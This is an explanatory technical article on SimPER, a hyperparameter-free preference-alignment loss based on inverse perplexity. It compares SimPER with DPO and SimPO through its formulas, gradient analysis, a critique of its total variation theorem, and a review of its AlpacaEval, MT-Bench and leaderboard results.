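# SimPER: preference alignment by optimizing inverse perplexity

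## What SimPER optimizes and how it differs from DPO and SimPO

SimPER, short for "Simple alignment with Perplexity optimization", is a training objective for language models. Developers use such objectives late in training, once a model can write fluently and follow instructions, to shift it towards the answers people prefer. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR as a simpler alternative to two established methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). The SimPER loss has no adjustable constants and needs only the model being trained, whereas DPO also needs a second, frozen model.

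### Preference pairs and the move away from reinforcement learning

All three methods learn from preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels can come from people or from another model. For some of their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used pairs labeled by a model. A language model wrote five responses to each prompt, a ranking model called PairRM scored them, and the best and worst became the pair.

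The older way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a three-stage pipeline. First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good example answers. Next, developers train a separate reward model to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to increase the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. RLHF works, but it takes a lot of computation to train several large models and generate new text throughout the final stage.

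DPO uses algebra to eliminate the reward model and the reinforcement learning from RLHF. The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the reference model is the frozen SFT model. The penalized problem in the last stage of RLHF has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Solving for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio of policy to reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term involves a sum over every possible response, so it can't be computed in practice. But DPO, like RLHF, uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another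 depends only on the difference in reward between the two. The term is the same for both responses, so it cancels.

What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, with every probability conditional on the prompt. For one pair, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

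where σ is the sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average over all pairs.

The formula uses the reference model as a baseline, so a response scores high when the policy makes it more probable than the reference model did. The constant β still reflects the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a smaller β leaves the policy freer to move. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* that the reference model's two terms together form a margin that differs from pair to pair. If the reference model already favours the chosen response, the policy has to favour it by more than the reference model does before the pair counts as correctly ranked.

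### SimPO: dropping the reference model

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) criticizes DPO's reference model on two grounds. It takes up memory and computing time, and it creates a mismatch between training, where DPO's score divides the policy's probability by the reference model's, and generation, which uses the policy alone. The mismatch was large. Almost half of the training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by DPO's own score had a chosen response with a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

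SimPO therefore scores a response by its average log-probability per token (a token is a word or fragment of a word). The averaging is called length normalization, and it matters because a response's total probability is a product of token probabilities. Every extra token multiplies in another number below one, so long responses look improbable whatever their quality. When Meng and colleagues took length normalization out, the trained model produced long, repetitive text. With $n_w$ and $n_l$ for the numbers of tokens, the SimPO loss is

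$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{n_l}\log \pi_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO keeps DPO's β, but without a reference model, β no longer controls the penalty for drifting from that model and only scales the difference between the two responses' scores. SimPO also adds a constant γ, the target margin: the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's by at least γ. In DPO, the reference model sets a separate margin for each pair, while SimPO uses one margin for the whole dataset, which the user has to choose. In the four main training setups of Meng and colleagues, the best β was 2.0 or 2.5, while the best γ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6.

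### SimPER: dropping the constants

Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower values mean that the model finds the text more predictable. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens at each step. Its inverse has a simple form. For a response of n tokens with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$,

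$$p_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{\text{Perplexity}(y)} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i\right) = (q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n)^{1/n}$$

The inverse perplexity is thus the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it always lies between 0 and 1. SimPER raises it for the chosen response and lowers it for the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{SimPER}} = -p_\theta(y_w) + p_\theta(y_l)$$

SimPO uses the same two quantities, though its usual form hides them. A little rearrangement gives

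$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)^{\beta}}{p_\theta(y_w)^{\beta} + e^{\gamma}\,p_\theta(y_l)^{\beta}}$$

SimPO removes DPO's reference model and adds length normalization and γ. SimPER keeps the length normalization but removes β, γ, the sigmoid and the logarithm. Xiao and colleagues describe the change from SimPO to SimPER on their conference poster as "removing the log term".

In a simple example, the policy gives the three tokens of the chosen response probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.16, or about 0.543. The rejected response has two tokens with probability 0.3 each, so its geometric mean is 0.3. The SimPER loss for this pair is −0.543 + 0.3, or about −0.243. The SimPO loss depends on the constants β and γ. It is about 0.60 with the values that Meng and colleagues settled on for the base version of Llama-3-8B (β = 2.0, γ = 1.0),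 and about 0.27 with their values for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B (β = 2.5, γ = 0.3). Computing the DPO loss would also require the reference model's probabilities for both responses.

In code, the SimPER loss takes a few lines:

```
# token_logps gives the log-probability of each response token
score_chosen   = mean(token_logps(policy, prompt, chosen))
score_rejected = mean(token_logps(policy, prompt, rejected))

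loss = -exp(score_chosen) + exp(score_rejected)
```

### A bounded loss with two separate terms

Since each inverse perplexity lies between 0 and 1, the SimPER loss for a pair lies between −1 and 1. The DPO and SimPO losses are never negative but have no upper bound, so a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong, perhaps because someone swapped the labels, can contribute an arbitrarily large loss.

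The other difference is how the loss combines the two responses' scores. DPO and SimPO put both scores into one sigmoid, which flattens out once the chosen response is far enough ahead. Rafailov and colleagues express this as a weight on each pair in the DPO update, which is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it ranks the pair clearly right. SimPO has a similar weight. Suppose the inverse perplexities are 0.9 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one. With β = 2.0 and γ = 1.0, SimPO's weight for this pair is about 0.03, so the pair has little effect on the update. SimPER has no such weight, so correctly ranked pairs continue to affect training. Moving the chosen response from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the loss by 0.01, whether the rejected response is at 0.1 or 0.99.

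*Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness. As the formula shows, the paper is right that SimPER optimizes two separate terms and that nothing in the loss marks the point at which the model has satisfied a preference. The paper also argues that SimPER cannot take the log-sigmoid form of DPO and SimPO, because a log-sigmoid is always negative while the negative of SimPER's loss is positive whenever the chosen response is ahead. But subtracting 1 from the negated loss makes it negative everywhere without affecting training, and a log-sigmoid can then match it.

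A loss without weights may be risky. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO without its weight could make the language model degenerate. But that version used log-probabilities, which have no lower limit, so its loss could keep falling as rejected responses became less probable. In SimPER, making a rejected response less probable can lower the loss only by a limited amount. In the example above, driving the rejected response's probability to zero would lower the loss by only 0.3. This bound therefore does some of what the weight does in DPO. The theoretical case for SimPER rests largely on a separate matter, the behavior of its gradients.

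### What "without hyperparameters" means

SimPER still has hyperparameters, which are settings that a developer fixes before training, so the paper's subtitle, which describes alignment "without hyperparameters", is not literally true. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the learning rate remains, and they searched over four values for it (3e-7, 5e-7, 6e-7 and 1e-6). They trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data) with batches of 128 pairs, a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, and a schedule that raises the learning rate and then lowers it. They took these general settings from SimPO, for which Meng and colleagues had already chosen the batch size and the single epoch by trying three values of each.

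The narrower claim that the loss function itself has no constant for the user to tune is true. The table shows what Xiao and colleagues list for each method. It covers DPO, SimPO and four of their other baselines: Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC). The last column gives the number of combinations in their search ranges, including the four learning rates.

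| Method | Constants in the loss | Reference model | Settings in the search grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | yes | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| IPO | β | yes | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| KTO | β and two weights λ | yes | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| CPO | β, λ | no | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| SLiC | δ, λ | no | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |
| SimPO | β, γ | no | 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 |
| SimPER | none | no | 4 |

A developer who tried every combination in the grid would train 48 models with SimPO, 12 with DPO and 4 with SimPER, and would have to start again for each new base model. Skipping the search is risky with SimPO because its results shift with γ from one model to the next. In practice, though, people probably search less than the full grid, since Meng and colleagues recommend a fairly narrow range for both constants (2.0 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for γ).

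The learning rate also matters. Meng and colleagues report that the best value varies between methods and that the choice has a large effect on benchmark scores. Their four SimPO setups each used a different learning rate, covering all four values in the search grid. SimPER might be less sensitive to the learning rate, but its developers searched over the same four values, which suggests they did not assume so.

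In the rearranged SimPO loss, β is an exponent on the geometric mean. SimPER also has an exponent, fixed at 1, but one could train on $p_\theta(y)^{\alpha}$ for some other α. A larger α would concentrate training on responses that already have high probability under the policy, while a very small one, with suitable rescaling, would turn the loss into a plain difference of average log-probabilities. The equal weight on the two terms is also a choice. The paper counts three hyperparameters for KTO, even though the search held two of them fixed at 1. By that standard SimPER has at least two, the exponent and the relative weight, also fixed at 1. Xiao and colleagues don't compare other exponents, so the case for 1 is that it is simple and performed well in their experiments.

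### Memory and running time

DPO training usually keeps two models of equal size in memory, the policy being trained and a frozen copy. For a model with 8 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, the frozen copy adds about 16 gigabytes. DPO also needs four forward passes per pair, because both models process both responses. SimPO and SimPER need no frozen copy and only two passes, but the overall savings are modest because updating the policy takes most of the memory and time in all three methods. On the Llama-3-8B base model, Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less running time and 10% less memory per GPU for SimPO than for a standard implementation of DPO.

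They add in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use. The reference model never changes, so a developer can run it over the dataset in advance, store two numbers for each pair, and unload it. Most implementations don't do this.

SimPER takes less time and memory per run than DPO, as SimPO does, but it doesn't improve on SimPO. Liao and colleagues timed both methods on four processors and measured 6.17 hours for SimPO and 6.92 for SimPER, with peak memory use of roughly 62% for each. DPO and two of its variants took close to 8 hours and used up to 82%. There is no reason in the formulas for SimPER to be slower than SimPO, so the difference may well be an accident of the setup. Most of SimPER's savings come from needing fewer tuning runs. At these speeds, the full search grids would take about 296 hours for SimPO, a little under 96 for DPO and 28 for SimPER.

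Dropping the reference model also has a drawback, because no term in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models stayed fairly close to it anyway, which they attribute to a small learning rate, a varied dataset and the general robustness of large models. They also warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. The same risk applies to SimPER, and because it removes β and γ, the learning rate is the developer's main remaining control over how far the model moves.

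## Theoretical arguments for why SimPER works

Xiao and colleagues support their loss with a gradient comparison and a theorem. The comparison suggests that SimPER can lower the likelihood of the rejected response with less harm to that of the chosen one than DPO or SimPO. This advantage holds for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly but reverses for the others. The theorem links SimPER to a distance between probability distributions. Its printed proof contains an error, and the repaired version supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws.

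### How strongly each response counts

The gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of each training step. Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the inverse perplexities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $s_w = \log p_w$ and $s_l = \log p_l$ for their average log-probabilities. Training moves against the gradient, so for one pair the two methods push the parameters in these directions:

$$\text{SimPO:}\quad \beta d\,(\nabla s_w - \nabla s_l), \qquad d = \frac{e^{\gamma} p_l^{\beta}}{p_w^{\beta} + e^{\gamma} p_l^{\beta}}$$

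$$\text{SimPER:}\quad p_w \nabla s_w - p_l \nabla s_l$$

The factor $d$ is SimPO's weight on the pair. Liao and colleagues show that DPO has the same structure, in which a single sigmoid weight multiplies the difference between two log-probability gradients.

Xiao and colleagues write the SimPER update as $\nabla p_w - \nabla p_l$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the inverse perplexities of the chosen and rejected responses. This makes the two terms look equally weighted. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the update equals $p_w\,\nabla \log p_w - p_l\,\nabla \log p_l$. SimPER therefore weights each response's log gradient by its inverse perplexity, while SimPO weights the two log gradients equally. If a rejected response is already unlikely under the policy, SimPER lowers its probability only slightly further.

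The table shows values calculated from these formulas, with β = 2.0 and γ = 1.0 for SimPO. Comparisons within a column or between the two SimPER columns are meaningful, but the overall scale of each method is not, because the learning rate and optimizer rescale it.

| $p_w$ | $p_l$ | SimPO, both responses | SimPER, chosen | SimPER, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
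| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.83 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

### Tokens that both responses share

The weights matter because the two responses often have text in common. Two solutions to a math problem may match for several lines before an arithmetic error in one of them. Training then raises the probability of the shared lines as part of the chosen response and lowers it as part of the rejected one. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) calls this conflict gradient entanglement. If the downward effect is stronger, the model becomes less likely to produce the correct steps.

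The net effect on an opening that both responses share can be calculated exactly, although neither paper does so. Each token's share of the update is its response's weight divided by that response's length, so the net weight on a shared token is $\beta d\,(1/n_w - 1/n_l)$ for SimPO and $p_w/n_w - p_l/n_l$ for SimPER. If both responses have 100 tokens, SimPO's two pushes cancel. With the values in the first row of the table, SimPER leaves a net upward push of 0.003 on each shared token, so it reinforces the common opening.

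After the responses diverge, the same tokens appear in different contexts, so their gradients are similar but not identical and no longer cancel exactly. SimPER still favors the chosen response when that response has the higher inverse perplexity.

In the last row of the table, the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one, and SimPER pushes it down twice as hard as it pushes the chosen response up. The shared opening gets a net downward push of 0.003 per token. Xiao and colleagues write that SimPER keeps rejected responses from overshadowing chosen ones, but this is true only when the chosen response is the more likely of the two.

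Another drawback of SimPER's weighting is that the model learns less from unlikely chosen responses. A response with an inverse perplexity of 0.05 gets a sixteenth of the weight of one at 0.8, even though it may contain the behavior that the model lacks. SimPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets wrong. Which weighting is better depends on the data, since a chosen response may be unlikely because it is new to the model or because it is bad.

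### Do rejected gradients explode?

Xiao and colleagues make a stronger claim about DPO and SimPO. They write SimPO's rejected term as $(\beta d/p_l)\,\nabla p_l$ and argue that dividing by $p_l$ produces a huge step as $p_l$ approaches zero. The chosen response's coefficient is $\beta d/p_w$, so the ratio of the rejected coefficient to the chosen one is $p_w/p_l$, which does grow without limit.

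The size of the rejected coefficient is another matter, because the sigmoid weight shrinks too. When $p_l$ is small and $p_w$ stays fixed,

$$\frac{\beta d}{p_l} \approx \frac{\beta e^{\gamma}}{p_w^{\beta}}\; p_l^{\,\beta - 1}$$

This approximation, which the paper does not give, goes to zero whenever β is above 1, as it normally is in SimPO. In the first three rows of the table, the coefficient falls from 2.7 to 1.4 to 0.15 as the rejected response becomes less likely. *RePO* (2025) takes this tendency to its limit. As β goes to infinity, SimPO's weight becomes binary and is zero for pairs the policy has separated well enough.

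DPO behaves differently because its β is much smaller, with Xiao and colleagues searching values from 0.01 to 0.1. If β is 0.1 and the rejected response becomes a million times less probable, the sigmoid weight stays above a quarter of its original value, so the coefficient on $\nabla \pi_\theta(y_l)$ grows at least 250,000-fold. The claim about coefficients therefore holds for DPO but not for SimPO at its usual settings.

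Even in DPO, a growing coefficient does not make the update explode, because $\nabla \pi_\theta(y_l)$ contains a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_l)$ that cancels the division. The remaining log-probability gradient is bounded at the model's output. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible token and converts the logits into probabilities. If a token has probability q, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − q, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01. Unlikely rejected tokens therefore get larger gradients than likely chosen ones, but these gradients are still bounded. Oh and colleagues also overlook this cancellation when they describe the log-probability gradient as growing in proportion to one over the probability.

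Xiao and colleagues also claim that SimPER's gradient has a smaller norm than SimPO's, but this is not always true either. In the second row of the table, SimPER's weight on the chosen response is 0.6 and SimPO's is 0.14.

A better argument for SimPER concerns pairs in which both responses lose probability together. SimPO's loss depends only on the ratio of $p_w$ to $p_l$, so it is the same at 0.6 and 0.3 as at 0.06 and 0.03. SimPER's loss rises from −0.3 to −0.03, so training discourages the joint decline. This again requires the chosen response to be the more probable one. If the chosen response starts at 0.3 and the rejected one at 0.6, the same tenfold decline lowers SimPER's loss from 0.3 to 0.03. Xiao and colleagues measured a smaller fall in the chosen responses' likelihood with SimPER than with SimPO, which suggests that pairs of the first kind outweighed the others in their data.

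### The theorem about total variation distance

The second argument concerns what the policy ends up learning. It compares two measures of how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ is from $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, the distribution of chosen responses for a prompt. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation distance (TVD) are

$$\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{chosen}}(y) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}, \qquad \text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y) - \pi_\theta(y)\right|$$

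KL becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response in the data, so minimizing it forces the policy to cover every response, including rare and bad ones. TVD never exceeds 1, and ignoring a rare response increases it only slightly.

Theorem 3.1 of Xiao and colleagues states that SFT approximately minimizes KL divergence, while SimPER approximately minimizes total variation distance. They conclude that SimPER is mode-seeking, meaning that it concentrates probability on the most likely responses instead of covering all of them. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain that this can help when a model can't match its target distribution exactly. Such a model may put probability on poor answers that lie between good ones, whereas a mode-seeking model concentrates on some of the good ones. They show that RLHF's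 objective is mode-seeking and that DPO's is not.

The SFT half of the theorem is a standard result. The SimPER half adapts a proof from *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) but drops a constant. As a result, the last line of the printed proof gives $-\pi_\theta(y_w)$, a negative number, as an upper bound on the TVD, which can't be negative.

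The repair is short if one applies the technique of Ji, Ke and colleagues to whole responses. Treat a single chosen response as a distribution with all its probability on that response. Its overlap with the policy is $\pi_\theta(y_w)$, so its TVD from the policy is $1 - \pi_\theta(y_w)$. TVD is also convex: the distance from an average of several distributions is at most the average of their distances. Averaging over the chosen responses gives

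$$\text{TVD}(\pi_{\text{chosen}}, \pi_\theta) \;\le\; 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_\theta(y_w)\right]$$

The constant 1 doesn't affect training, so raising the average probability of the chosen responses lowers an upper bound on the TVD. The proof drops the rejected term, using only the fact that it is positive and that removing it therefore makes the loss smaller. The theorem would also hold for a loss with no rejected responses.

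### A bound with a different minimum

Lowering an upper bound need not lower the distance itself. Suppose that for some prompt, 60% of the chosen responses are A and 40% are B. The example is not from either paper, but the calculation is simple:

| Policy | TVD | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60% A, 40% B | 0 | 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48 |
| 100% A | 0.4 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

TVD is lowest when the policy reproduces the data, but the bound is lowest when the policy always answers A. The mode-seeking here therefore comes from the bound, and minimizing TVD itself would not cause it in a model flexible enough to match the data. Ji, Ke and colleagues show that the TVD gradient becomes zero once the policy gives a response as much probability as the data does. The gradient of the bound has no such cutoff. For the loss that Xiao and colleagues analyze, this example contradicts their remark that SFT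 and SimPER would reach the same policy with complete data and unlimited computation.

The gap between bound and distance also grows with the variety of the data. When the policy matches the data exactly, the distance is zero, but the bound equals one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is close to 1 for a prompt with many equally good answers. Ji, Ke and colleagues treated this as a practical problem. Their method weights each token's log-probability by a factor that a constant adjusts. The settings range from the TVD end, where the factor is the token's probability (the bound above, applied to tokens), to ordinary SFT. On varied synthetic data, small models trained from scratch learned more slowly near the TVD end, and the best constant, 10⁻⁷, was very close to SFT. Some down-weighting of improbable tokens helped on real translation, summarization and story-writing tasks.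 SimPER starts from a model that already writes fluently, so fewer of its chosen responses should be very improbable.

### What length normalization changes

Theorem 3.1 leaves out length normalization "for simplicity", but the loss would hardly work without it. If each of 300 tokens has probability 0.5, the whole response has probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. Without normalization, the gradient of the response's log-probability would be multiplied by this number, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. A 50-token response with the same token probabilities would get about 10⁷⁵ times as much weight, so the shortest responses would contribute almost all of the gradient. With length normalization, both responses have an inverse perplexity of 0.5. In an ablation by Xiao and colleagues, removing the normalization lowered most benchmark scores. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024)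 also argues from first principles that length normalization helps this family of methods, especially when a model has labeled the data.

Restoring the normalization weakens the argument for mode-seeking. The following calculation goes beyond the published proof. Suppose that all responses have n tokens, that the policy can assign them any probabilities, and that training uses only the chosen term. If a response makes up a share c of the chosen data, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to $c^{\,n/(n-1)}$. In the 60/40 example, the best policy gives A a probability of 69% if responses have two tokens and 60.03% if they have 300. For long responses, the chosen term alone has nearly the same optimum as SFT.

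The rejected term can still concentrate probability. Suppose annotators compare A and B many times and prefer A in 60% of cases. SimPER's average loss is then $-0.2\,p_A + 0.2\,p_B$, which is lowest when the policy never produces B. DPO's loss is lowest when the sigmoid of the score difference equals 0.6, so it preserves the disagreement. The rejected term, which the proof discards, is therefore the strongest reason to expect mode-seeking from SimPER. Training stops long before either optimum, so this argument indicates only a tendency.

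The same example is relevant to Liao and colleagues' warning that methods such as SimPER may degrade when preferences are inconsistent. If annotators split evenly, SimPER's two terms cancel and the model learns nothing from the comparisons. If annotators slightly favor one response, SimPER keeps pushing the model toward it, whereas DPO would level off.

### SimPER as offline reinforcement learning

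Oh and colleagues offer another way to understand the loss. They study an objective called Off-RL, a form of policy-gradient reinforcement learning that trains on a fixed set of responses instead of generating new ones. Each response y has a reward R of +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is incorrect, and training maximizes the average of

$$R \cdot \pi_\theta(y)^{1/n}$$

where n is the response's length. The second factor is the inverse perplexity. To obtain SimPER, give the chosen response a reward of +1 and the rejected response a reward of −1. The two contributions add up to $p_w - p_l$, which is the SimPER loss with its sign reversed, so maximizing one is the same as minimizing the other. Oh and colleagues complete the proof by differentiating both objectives. In each case, a response contributes

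$$R \times \pi_\theta(y)^{1/n} \times \frac{1}{n}\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The reward sets the direction of the update, the inverse perplexity sets its strength, and the last factor is the gradient of the average log-probability.

The inverse-perplexity weight can therefore be interpreted as a partial correction for training on a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training responses, so it rarely trains on responses to which it assigns low probability. In a fixed dataset, those responses appear as often as any others, and the weight reduces their influence. The correction is loose because an exact one would divide the policy's probability for the whole response by the probability with which the dataset's source produced it. SimPER uses a per-token average and does not divide by the source's probability.

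Ji, Ke and colleagues found a similar link between their TVD method and GOLD, an earlier offline reinforcement learning method for text generation. GOLD also gives more weight to responses that already have high probability under the model, and in their comparison it produced the most repetitive and least diverse text. This is some evidence that such weighting can narrow a model's output.

In the reinforcement learning view, each response has its own reward, so the data don't have to come in pairs, and the same objective works with larger groups or graded scores. Weighting SimPER's two terms equally amounts to choosing rewards of +1 and −1.

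Oh and colleagues also call the protection that the weighting provides reactive, because the weight on a rejected response falls only after the response has lost probability. By then, the tokens it shares with correct responses may have lost probability too. The problem should be greatest early in training if the model wrote both responses itself, because their inverse perplexities are then likely to be close and SimPER, like SimPO, weights both almost equally.

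## Benchmark comparisons and ablations in the original paper

Xiao and colleagues compared SimPER with six other methods on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. SimPER had the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 2, the main chat benchmark, with all four models. It also avoided the large drop in math scores that SimPO caused. The math result is more convincing, because the win-rate gains over SimPO range from negligible to substantial and the baseline win rates exactly match those in an earlier paper.

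### Models, data and baselines

The main experiments copy the design of Meng and colleagues. They use the base and instruct versions of two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The base versions have only been trained to predict text, so they first go through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then train on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The instruct versions come already tuned by their developers. Their preference pairs take only the prompts from UltraFeedback. The starting model generated the responses, and PairRM ranked them.

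The paper compares SimPER with DPO, IPO, KTO, CPO, SLiC and SimPO. A separate experiment uses a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, trained on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models and tests all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results compare training methods on small, older models and don't measure how much a current model would gain.

### Win rates on AlpacaEval 2

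For each of AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Such judges tend to favor long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result with the effect of length removed. Each cell below gives the length-controlled rate first and the raw rate second, in percent.

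| Setup | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SimPER | SimPER's gain over SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 8.4 / 6.2 | 15.1 / 12.5 | 21.5 / 20.8 | 22.4 / 21.3 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| Mistral instruct | 17.1 / 14.7 | 26.8 / 24.9 | 32.1 / 34.8 | 37.8 / 39.5 | 5.7 / 4.7 |
| Llama-3 base | 6.2 / 4.6 | 18.2 / 15.5 | 22.0 / 20.3 | 25.2 / 22.9 | 3.2 / 2.6 |
| Llama-3 instruct | 26.0 / 25.3 | 40.3 / 37.9 | 44.7 / 40.5 | 48.5 / 45.7 | 3.8 / 5.2 |

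The paper's text reports a raw win rate gain of "4.9 to 5.2 points" on Llama-3, but its table shows gains of 2.6 and 5.2 points.

Xiao and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. Meng and colleagues give standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.4 points for SimPO's win rates. If SimPER's scores are about as noisy and the errors are independent, the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.0 points. The raw gains on the two instruct models are then more than twice that standard deviation, the gain on Llama-3 base is about one and a half times it, and the gain on Mistral base is well within it. Both methods were tested on the same questions, which probably makes the true error smaller, but retraining with a different random seed could shift the scores by an amount not measured here.

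The baseline scores are a bigger concern. Xiao and colleagues write that they thoroughly tuned every baseline and reported its best performance. But all 84 of their scores for the SFT models and the six baselines on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench are identical to those that Meng and colleagues had published. Models sample their answers at random on AlpacaEval 2, so new runs would be unlikely to reproduce every score exactly. The table also repeats an apparent mix-up from Meng and colleagues' paper, whose main table gives SLiC win rates of 12.3 and 13.7 for Llama-3 base, while its more detailed table assigns those numbers to CPO.

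Reusing published scores saves computing time and is reasonable. SimPO, the main competitor, was tuned by its developers, who picked its best result from a much larger search than SimPER needed, which if anything favors SimPO. However, Meng and colleagues trained on eight H100 processors and Xiao and colleagues on four A100s, with separate judging runs, and these differences could have raised or lowered SimPER's measured gain. Retraining SimPO alongside SimPER would have removed this uncertainty.

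The quality of the labels also matters more than the choice between these two losses. In July 2024, Meng and colleagues relabeled the Llama-3 instruct data with a stronger ranking model, ArmoRM. SimPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, and DPO's rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, about level with SimPER's 48.5% on the old labels. Xiao and colleagues used the old labels throughout. But the update does support Xiao and colleagues' complaint about tuning, since Meng and colleagues used β = 10 and γ = 3 for SimPO on the new data, both far outside the range they had searched before.

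### MT-Bench and the limits of a model judge

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The methods' scores differ little. In the four setups, in table order, SimPER scores 7.5, 7.8, 7.7 and 8.2, and SimPO scores 7.3, 7.6, 7.7 and 8.0. IPO reaches 8.3 on Llama-3 instruct, where the starting model already gets 8.1. According to both papers, small differences on this benchmark mean little. Meng and colleagues also ran Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions that distinguished the methods better, but Xiao and colleagues left it out.

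In one example from the SimPER paper, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the SimPER model's escargot recipe to SimPO's, even though SimPER's leaves out the step of adding the snails. SimPER's recipe is long, with separate lists of ingredients and equipment, and includes filling the shells with garlic butter and baking them. SimPO's recipe is shorter but includes the missing step. Xiao and colleagues present SimPER's answer as better structured and more helpful. A single example can't show how often a model judge misses such errors, but it is a reason to look at benchmarks with checkable answers.

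### Ten leaderboard tasks

Xiao and colleagues took ten such tasks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They cover knowledge and science questions (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and ARC), reasoning (BBH, MuSR and Winograd), math (GSM8K and MATH), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and following instructions exactly (IFEval). The paper ranks the seven training methods on each task and averages each method's ranks.

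| Setup | SimPER's average rank | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 2.0 | KTO, 2.5 |
| Llama-3 base | 1.3 | SimPO, 3.4 |
| Mistral instruct | 1.5 | KTO, 3.2 |
| Llama-3 instruct | 1.7 | DPO, 3.0 |

SimPER ranks first in 30 of the 40 comparisons and beats SimPO in 35. Winning that often would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good, although the tasks overlap and each setup has only one trained model per method. An average rank doesn't show the size of the differences, many of which are tiny. On Llama-3 base, SimPER leads GPQA with 33.80 against KTO's 33.72. No method scores above 9% on MATH in any setup.

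SimPER's gain is clearer on IFEval, where it beats the best baseline by 1.5 to 3.2 points. The paper's text gives the range as 1.48 to 4.2, but 4.2 matches the gain over SimPO, which wasn't the best baseline in that setup. SimPER's largest loss to SimPO is on TruthfulQA with Llama-3 instruct, where it scores 55.71 and SimPO scores 60.70. It also does worse than SimPO on Winograd with both base models and on ARC with both instruct models.

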